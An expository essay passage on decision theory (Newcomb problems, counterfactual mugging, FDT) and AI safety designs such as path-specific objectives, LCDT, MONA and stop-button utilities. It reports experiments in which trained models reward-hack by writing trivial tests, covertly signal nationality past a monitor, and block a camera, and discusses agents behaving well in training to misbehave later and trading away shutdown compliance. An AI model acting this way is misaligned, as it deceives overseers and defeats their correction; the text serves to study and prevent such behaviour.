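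Carlsmith accepts that a critic must therefore say which rewrites count as evidence against a theory. The critic could consider only problems that are fair in some sense, or only rewrites that are useful in many situations. Carlsmith relies more on the case of the identical programs, which involves no predictor. An agent that follows CDT would rewrite itself to send the million if it could do so before its owners copied it, but not afterwards. Carlsmith thinks the argument for sending the million is equally good before and after the copying.

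The comparison with vaccines won't persuade him, because it assumes that only causal influence matters, nor will his argument persuade someone who thinks that each program controls only its own choice. The case for calling CDT arbitrary therefore depends largely on the older dispute about whether correlations should count. Both sides can still accept that an agent that follows CDT, expects to meet predictors and can rewrite itself has a reason to stop following CDT. Its builders should therefore not assume that it will keep the decision theory it started with.

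### Choosing a policy in advance

Followers of EDT have a related problem. In another case from Everitt and his co-authors, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. A follower of EDT refuses because it expects to be poorer if it looks, even though looking is free and the information is accurate. Once it knew what was in the box, its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, so it would take both boxes.

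*Updateless choice* avoids this by keeping the agent's point of view fixed. The agent chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything and keeps to it, so it can look in the box and still take only one.

The hardest case for this approach is the *counterfactual mugging*, which Nesov introduced in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000 only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money.

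Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 if the predictor is always right, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right only with probability p, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better if p is above 50.5 per cent. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100.

Once the agent has seen tails, both CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay. Paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, and since the agent is certain of tails, paying is no evidence that it will receive anything.

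The agent's concern has moved here too, but because of what it has learned rather than what it can influence. Before the toss, it gave heads and tails equal weight. After seeing tails, a normal agent gives no weight to what would have happened on heads. If it still gave heads a weight of v, and tails a weight of 1, it would pay the 100 whenever v was above 0.01, since 10,000v would then exceed 100. An updateless agent keeps v at 1, so it pays.

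The obvious objection is that the agent is paying for something it knows is unreal, since the coin landed tails and nobody anywhere receives $10,000. Members of distant civilizations, by contrast, exist even if nobody here can influence them. The objection is weaker if the coin is a quantum device and the Everett interpretation is true, because someone very like the agent then sees heads and gets the money. But an updateless agent also pays when the coin is an ordinary one.

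Philosophers sometimes express the objection as a principle of guaranteed payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. Carlsmith suspects that a plausible version of EDT would have to break this principle, and he doesn't consider that decisive. A reader asked him whether an agent that had committed itself in advance would break it, since such an agent no longer has a choice. Carlsmith agreed that it would not if the commitment really removed the choice. But people can break many commitments, such as promises. The counterfactual mugging is hardest to accept for an agent that never made any commitment and must now decide whether to pay the $100.

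*Parfit's hitchhiker* is an easier case. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to the city only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they arrive. In the city, the man would be better off keeping his money, but having a policy of paying saves his life. In the mugging, an agent with the same kind of policy may pay and get nothing. Someone can therefore think the man should pay the driver without thinking the agent should pay the mugger.

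Updateless choice also requires a starting point, and Carlsmith thinks it is very unclear which to use. Suppose the mugger's payment depended on whether the trillionth digit of π was even, instead of on a coin toss, and he now shows that it is odd. An agent that chooses as if it did not yet know the digit pays him, as it would if he had tossed a coin. This raises the question of how much more mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. Nesov warns that an agent that sets aside too much knowledge has too many possible situations to consider and may be unable to work out what to do under its policy.

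An artificial agent could choose its policy from the standpoint of its activation, but that date can be arbitrary too. The agent refuses to pay if its designers load the result of the coin toss into its memory before activation, but pays if they tell it one minute later. Fixing the point of view also doesn't determine which connections count, since an agent that chooses its policy at activation by CDT still ignores a predictor who examined its blueprints the day before.

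Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT) to deal with both problems. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that may also operate elsewhere, for example in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of it, and asks which output would have the best results. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses an extended kind of causal graph to classify FDT alongside CDT and EDT.

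### What language models say

Researchers have begun to test which of these theories language models favour. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a question set, now known as DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands the theories, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. These questions have correct answers, and random guessing gets 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether it would take one box.

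The 2024 study found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to favour taking one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2026 when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, suggests that the more capable models may actually be moving towards FDT, which the questions do not distinguish from EDT. Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly.

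In reply to the commentary, people who worked on the questions explain that EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of them. After excluding questions that also tested something else, one of these people found 17 where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She thinks FDT agrees with EDT on 13 of the 17, so a hidden preference for FDT would not explain the model's answers to those. An updateless agent would depart from ordinary EDT on only two of the 17, and the team plans to add more questions of that kind.

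Some questions are also poor measures of a model's views. In one, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The scoring counts this as support for CDT, but the answer may reflect only the view that the assistant had no such duty.

Informal tests give similar results. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, reports that every model its author tried took one box. A reader suspected that the models had learned this from LessWrong, an online forum where many people favour one box, because some models called the predictor "Omega", as people on the forum do.

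*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes a similar test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. When the author reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, one model declined to answer and two, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both. The author suggests that models that switched were not reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value under EDT is about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. A consistent EDT agent would therefore switch unless it thought the predictor was more than 99.95 per cent accurate. Grok 4 calculated similar figures and still took one box.

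The models that answered also chose smoking in the imaginary world where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. This fits CDT and FDT, and also EDT if the agent takes its own craving into account. These results are only suggestive, because each question was asked only a few times and two of the models had access to personal settings.

### What language models do

A model that recommends taking one box may act differently when it makes a decision itself. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions early signs that models cooperate with a twin less often than they take one box, although the two problems have the same structure. It also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

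Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices more directly. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, ten times at each setting. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When the instructions said how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

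The other three behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, even when told that the other player was completely similar to it. It tended to reason about the other player as a separate agent it could not control, as CDT would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity score of 80 per cent but never at 100 per cent, a pattern that no standard decision theory would recommend. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

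The similarity score at which a model starts to cooperate does not identify its decision theory, because the score can be interpreted in different ways. In the earlier game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If a score of s is the probability that both players make the same choice, EDT recommends cooperating when 3s > s + 4(1 − s), or when s is above 2/3. But if s is the probability that the other player copies the model's choice, and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the threshold is 1/3. Most models that calculated an expected value made an assumption of the second kind.

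The models may also have cooperated partly because of the wording. Three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5, sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described the same information as a measure of difference. An agent reasoning about how its choice correlated with another's should have responded differently in these cases.

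The models had nothing to gain or lose in these hypothetical games, and they could probably recognise the prisoner's dilemma from their training data. A model that cooperates here might not cooperate when bargaining for a user against a copy of itself, particularly if the situation doesn't look like a famous puzzle. The opinion surveys and the choice experiment also mostly used different models, so they don't show how often a given model's choices contradict its stated opinions.

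They also do not show how much a model cares about what it cannot affect. In both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, the model chooses between its own future payoffs. To measure its concern for the past, researchers could adapt the Predictors' offer so that the model must accept a small loss now as evidence that a larger loss did not already happen. They could then vary the size of the past loss. If predictions are 99 per cent accurate, a model that follows EDT and starts to accept when the past loss is ten times the present one gives past losses about a tenth of the weight it gives present ones. A model that follows CDT would refuse at every ratio, so this test could not measure its concern for the past.

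## Objectives that count only some causal routes

Designers sometimes want an artificial agent to disregard outcomes that it can easily affect. Suppose a program recommends articles and gets a reward for every click. It can earn more clicks by finding articles its users like, or by gradually changing their tastes until they like whatever it shows them. Its designers may want to reward only the clicks it earns the first way.

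Designers could reward a recommender program for giving users good tastes as well as for getting clicks, but somebody would have to decide which tastes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. One example is people's political beliefs. Designers may disagree about which beliefs are best, and even if they agreed, they might think it wrong for a program to steer people towards them. The law can also rule out a reward, for instance by forbidding a trading program to push up a share price on purpose. And if an agent can alter the software that calculates its reward, a penalty for doing so may not work, because the agent could delete the penalty too.

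Giving the users' tastes a weight of zero would not stop the program from changing them. Its objective already places no value on tastes for their own sake, and the program changes them only because they affect clicks. Similarly, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can be indifferent to the prediction itself but still want the million dollars that depends on it.

### A test for incentives

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has separate kinds of node for the agent's decisions, its utility and everything else that matters. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become fitter. The person's physical activity affects both her fitness and the step count on her tracker. The program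 sees only the step count, so an arrow runs from the step count to its decision. Another runs from the decision to her fitness, which is the program's utility.

Designers can use such a diagram to check which parts of the world an agent might gain from controlling. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt test whether the arrows lead from the decision to a variable and then on to utility. If they do, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable; otherwise it has none. The arrows are not enough to establish that the agent actually has the incentive, because they show what influences what but not by how much.

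In the fitness example, an arrow leads from physical activity to fitness, but none leads from the program's decision to physical activity. The program therefore has no incentive to control how much the person exercises, even though its success depends heavily on her exercise. If eating more would give her the energy to go running, the diagram should also have an arrow from the decision to physical activity. The program may then have an incentive to choose her meals for their effect on her exercise.

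An agent never has a control incentive over an outcome it cannot affect, however much it cares about that outcome, because no causal path leads from its decision to the outcome. The recommender has an incentive to control its users' tastes because its choice of articles influences those tastes, which in turn influence later clicks. Removing either causal link would remove the incentive, but the designers cannot stop articles from influencing people, or people from clicking on what they like. They can only change what the program's objective counts, or which effects its model attributes to its actions.

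### Holding tastes at their default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt build on a method that Judea Pearl introduced in 2001 for measuring how much of a cause's effect travels along particular routes. Let a be the action under consideration, d a default action and Z the sensitive variable, which here is the users' tastes. Z(a) is the value that Z would have if the agent did a, and U(a, Z) is the utility of doing a when the sensitive variable has the value Z. Then

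total effect of a = U(a, Z(a)) − U(d, Z(d))

path-specific effect of a = U(a, Z(d)) − U(d, Z(d))

In the second formula, tastes stay as they would have been under the default, while the action has its usual effects by every other route. An agent with a path-specific objective chooses the action with the largest path-specific effect. The last term is the same for every action, so the agent only has to maximise U(a, Z(d)).

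Suppose honest recommendations get 10 clicks now and 10 later, while manipulative ones get 8 now but 20 later because they shift users' tastes. If honest recommendations are the default, the two ways of counting give the following totals.

| | Clicks now | Later clicks, tastes free to shift | Total | Later clicks, tastes at default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
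| Manipulative | 8 | 20 | 28 | 10 | 18 |

An agent that maximises the total effect manipulates its users, because manipulation brings 28 clicks and honesty brings 20. If tastes are held at their default, later clicks are 10 either way, so honesty scores 20 and manipulation 18. The agent may still predict that manipulation would bring 28 clicks, but its objective does not count the extra 10 because they would come from a change in tastes.

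In another example from the same paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives it a reward of 1. The short way would give it 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can clear the way by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put, so it goes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

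Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested an agent that had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way on purpose, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They see this flexibility as an advantage over an agent that would never use the short way. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

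The designers have to choose the default. In the clicks example, any default would favour honesty, because later clicks would be equal whatever tastes the designers held fixed. In the ice cream example, the choice matters. If the designers assumed that the person would step aside, the agent would value the short way at 10 and keep trying to use it while the person was still there.

The most principled way to set the sensitive variable's default value is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust. If they cannot do that, they can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze it at its present value. In each case, the default must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, because the agent could then gain by influencing it.

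### A simulated recommender

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three options in a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had designed. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and each recommender was a small neural network that received a reward of 1 for every click. Users who clicked became more likely to come back, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they had seen. The simulation ran for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones.

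The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it acceptable for a recommender to win loyal users by serving them well. They used default tastes when scoring the recommenders to decide which to copy. One version used the users' original tastes, and another used the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. The third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

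Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in users' tastes, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. None noticeably reduced the accuracy of the recommendations or the change in loyalty, and each added less than 15 per cent to the training time. A method from the earlier study, which kept moving recommenders between groups of users, reduced the change in tastes at first but increased it in the end.

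Tastes still changed under the path-specific objective. They changed even when the recommendations were random, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. An accurate recommender speeds this up by repeatedly showing people the same kind of article. The experiment shows that removing an incentive to change tastes can reduce the change, but also that tastes can change for other reasons.

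### Side effects and missing evidence

An agent with no incentive to change people's tastes also has none to protect them. Suppose the recommender could also use sensational headlines, which get 11 clicks now but only 4 later, because users tire of reading. With tastes held at their default, this option scores 11 + 10 = 21 and beats honesty, although the real total is 15. A penalty for changing tastes would discourage the headlines, but it would also discourage a good article that gave somebody a new interest.

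Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes two kinds of incentive. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when it can gain utility by influencing a variable. It has an impact incentive when it tends to influence the variable, even as a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive but may leave the impact incentive.

An objective that counts only some causal routes is safe only if the sensitive variable is what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call "stable", which means that side effects are unlikely to do much harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable, since most people hear many conflicting opinions and still think for themselves. But if the articles that a user finds most interesting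 also happen to radicalise him, a program that only tries to interest him will radicalise him even though it has no incentive to. Designers can sometimes show that a variable is unstable by finding an example of such harm, but it is hard to prove that a variable is stable.

Estimating a path-specific effect is also difficult when the effect takes more than one step. Suppose a recommendation makes a user visit the site more often. Frequent visits lead to more clicks, which the designers want to count, but the visits also change her tastes, which the designers want to hold fixed. The designers would have to know how often she would click if she visited frequently but her tastes developed as if she did not. No experiment can produce such a user. The designers can calculate the answer in a simulation, where they know how every variable responds to the others, but with real people they have to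 make further assumptions.

They also have to draw an accurate diagram of the situation and find a way to observe things like beliefs. The choice of what to treat as delicate is partly moral. For example, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt allowed the recommender to pursue its users' loyalty, but someone worried about compulsive use might treat loyalty as delicate too.

### Agents that ignore their influence on others

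To prevent deception, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes that an agent choose its actions as if they could not change what anyone does. An agent normally deceives people to change what they do, so an agent that chooses this way has no reason to deceive them.

LCDT stands for "lonely CDT". An LCDT agent chooses as CDT recommends, but first it cuts the last arrow in every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It predicts that other agents will act as they would on average if it chose its actions with a fixed set of probabilities.

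One of the proposal's tests involves imitating a human. To add some numbers, suppose an agent earns 1 for each of the first nine rounds in which it does the same as the human, and 100 for matching the human in the tenth. In the tenth round, the human picks one of two actions at random, unless the agent was wrong in all nine earlier rounds, in which case the human copies the agent. Imitating the human throughout earns 9 + 50 = 59 on average, but deliberately getting the first nine rounds wrong earns 100, so CDT recommends getting them wrong. An LCDT agent imitates the human every time because it assumes that its earlier answers will not affect what the human does.

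In another test, an agent cannot tell whether it is in training or in use. If it misbehaves in training, it gets a reward of 1 and the test ends. If it behaves well, it moves on to use, where misbehaving gets a reward of 4 and behaving well gets nothing. Always misbehaving gives a reward of 1, but misbehaving with probability 0.5 at each stage gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to behave well in training some of the time.

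An LCDT agent always misbehaves, even in training. Its action there has to pass through an overseer, so the agent assumes the action makes no difference and considers only what it could gain in real use. This counts as a success under the proposal, because the designers see the misbehaviour while they can still correct it.

However, this prevents the agent from achieving anything through other people. It would see no point in asking someone to open a door. As a recommender, it would treat its users' clicks as independent of its recommendations. If it assigned fixed probabilities of one half each to honesty and manipulation, it would expect 9 clicks now and 15 later whatever it did, so it would have no reason to prefer honesty.

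Supporters of LCDT would therefore use it mainly for simulation. An LCDT agent could try to predict what an ideal adviser would say, such as a person who can consult simulated copies of herself, each of which can consult further copies. The agent's score would depend only on how closely its answer matched the adviser's, so it would not need to influence anyone. However, the answer would be only as good as the adviser, and an error in the model of the person could grow with each layer of copies.

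Readers of the proposal raised several objections. In one, an LCDT agent is deciding whether to burn somebody's kite. It starts out thinking the owner is equally likely to move the kite left, move it right or wave his arms angrily. It has to keep these probabilities when it considers burning the kite, so it sees a two-thirds chance that he will go on flying a kite that no longer exists. Another reader suggests the agent would picture the owner miming. A defender of LCDT accepts this because the agent can still learn from an accurate model of the world and uses the distorted one only to make decisions.

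More practically, the agent may ignore any harm that comes about through other agents' decisions. It might delete itself to free some disk space, assuming that its future self would carry on as before. The defender of LCDT replies that it would do this in training, where the designers could notice and correct it. LCDT is meant to expose an agent's faults, not remove them. But if an agent is indifferent to so many kinds of harm, the designers may struggle to find any goal that makes it behave acceptably.

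The agent can also interfere with people without influencing their decisions. If it expects someone to press button A, it can swap the wires so that A does what B used to do. Defenders answer that the agent would have no reason to hide the wiring, since it thinks nobody would act differently after finding out.

The method also requires the agent to recognise other agents. If it represented a person as a network of nerve cells, none of which is an agent, it would cut no arrows and could manipulate the person as freely as before. The agent can also still pursue long-term plans. If its fixed probabilities led it to expect to run a factory later, it might start building one today, because no other agent's decision lies on the causal path from today's work to the finished building.

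### Training one step at a time

Designers of modern AI systems rarely write down a utility function or a diagram for the system to use. Instead, they train the system by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, as when a program first disables a sensor and then does something the sensor would have recorded.

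Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to prevent such plans even when nobody can recognise them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA reinforce different sums at each step:

ordinary: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Under MONA, an agent can therefore learn to take actions whose benefits all come later, but only if the overseer can see beforehand why those actions are a good idea.

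In a causal influence diagram of ordinary training, paths lead from each action through later states of the world to later rewards. Under MONA, an action's utility excludes later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to control the present reward and the overseer's approval, so it could try to make the overseer think well of a bad action.

With MONA, the recommender would immediately get 10 for honesty and 8 for manipulation. If the overseer expected 10 later clicks either way, the totals would be 20 and 18, the same as when tastes were held at their default. But the overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens later. If the overseer waited to count the later clicks, the totals would be 20 and 28, and training would reinforce manipulation.

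The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. It got a small reward if the tests were correct and a larger one if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Under MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

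In the second, the same kind of model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor checked for any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

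Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the debts of one applicant, a Welsh teacher whose income was only slightly higher than her expenses, as low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money to spare. The monitor hardly ever objected. Changing the nationalities made the model's decisions much less accurate, which shows that it was using them. Under MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationalities had no effect.

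The monitor does not seem to have caused the hinting. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The task ended when the camera saw a box fall in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but an agent trained with MONA did not.

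A fourth test, with agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled into it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### How good the approval has to be

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that MONA can lead to the best possible policy if the approval is ideal. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert, measured by the original reward. With an ordinary overseer, MONA will usually get less reward than unrestricted training. It would probably not have found AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, because top players first took that move for a blunder, and an overseer who approved only of moves that looked good would have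 discouraged it.

Overseers may want to improve their approval by looking at results, and a further test with the loan applications shows a risk in doing so. The researchers based approval on what a separate copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten text. The copy was not learning, so the two could not develop a code together, but the first model still learned to write in a tone that swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

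Asking better-informed people for predictions has a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hints about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the rewritten application without knowing why it would succeed. The recommender's overseer could make the same mistake by trusting a forecast of 20 later clicks.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats the experiment with the boxes. Using the original team's data, it confirms that ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with ideal approval never did. It also tests agents trained with overseers that have to learn what to approve of. The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. The paper suggests that these agents had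 not trained for long enough, since the runs were small. Either way, the result is poor evidence that MONA is practical with realistic approval, because the agent rarely finished its task.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers can make the steps shorter, so that each is easier to judge, but a capable enough agent may still do serious harm in one short step. They can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead, which usually improves its performance and makes hacking more likely. But in one of the paper's examples, an agent that considers only the next step earns 91, while one that considers two earns −91. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought it better to look for reward hacking and correct it.

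### Where to put the restriction

Designers who want an agent to ignore some of its influence can build that restriction into its utility function, its model of what depends on its action, or its training signal.

| Method | What it restricts | What the designers must identify | What the recommender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Which effects count towards utility | The sensitive variable and a default | Gives honest recommendations |
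| LCDT | What the agent takes its action to influence | Which parts of the world are agents | Has no preference |
| MONA | Which rewards reinforce an action | Steps that an overseer can judge | Gives honest recommendations, unless the overseer approves of manipulation |

The first two can lead to the same choices. An agent that evaluates its options with tastes held fixed might not care about effects that work through tastes, or it might reason as if it had no such effects, and it would choose the same way in either case. Similarly, we cannot tell from an agent's ordinary choices whether it has stopped caring about the past or merely cannot affect it. The difference matters if the agent also uses its model for something else. For example, a recommender that believed it could not change tastes would give its owners a poor forecast of next year's clicks. LCDT avoids this problem by cutting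 causal links in the agent's model only at the moment of decision.

Path-specific objectives can exclude less of an agent's influence than LCDT does. A path-specific objective can let the recommender try to please its users while ignoring its effect on their tastes. Under LCDT, an agent ignores all the influence it has through other agents' decisions, good or bad. LCDT is therefore useful when designers fear deception but cannot list all the ways it might happen, though it is unsuitable for most jobs that involve working with people.

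Designers can restrict how a neural network is trained even if they cannot read its goals. Path-specific objectives may also have to be applied through training. In the simulated recommender, the restriction affected only the score that decided which networks to copy. However, the training signal does not fully determine an agent's goals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could plan a reward hack because of goals it learned elsewhere, even though MONA does not encourage it to. An agent with an explicit utility function would not have this problem, but nobody knows how to give one to a large language model.

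Putting the restriction in the utility function can create new problems if the function covers only some possible situations. *Stop button* uses such functions to design an AI system that lets people switch it off and does not try to influence whether they do. The system's utility has two parts. One depends on how well it would do its job if nobody tried to press the button, and the other on whether it would shut down if somebody did. Each part treats whether anybody tries to press the button as fixed, so the system gains nothing by persuading people either way.

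One drawback is that the system ignores useful evidence. Suppose people will press a button if a coin lands heads, and the system can see the coin before it makes either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 10 if they press the button, a staple is worth 8 if they don't, and anything else is worth nothing. A sensible system would make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, averaging 9. A system that gives each part of its utility full weight whatever the coin shows will always make a paperclip, because 10 is more than 8, and will average 5.

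The separation can also fail if the system bargains. Suppose the system values shutting down at 100 if somebody tries to press the button. A reliable predictor offers to add 1,000 to the value of the system's work if nobody tries, provided the system would have ignored the button if somebody had. The offer resembles the counterfactual mugging. A system that chooses its policy in advance and adds the two parts together will accept, since it gains 1,000 in one part and loses 100 in the other. If somebody then tries to press the button, the system will carry on working. The designers could raise the value of shutting down, but a larger offer would have the same effect.

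Some goals would also undo the separation without any bargain. If the system's goal is to prevent torture in every possible situation, the part of its utility calculated on the assumption that nobody presses the button will still give it a reason to care about what happens when somebody does. The designers could avoid both problems by giving the system a goal that concerns only what actually happens, such as making staples, and by building it to refuse bargains. But a system that follows CDT and expects to meet predictors may have a reason to rewrite itself to accept bargains.
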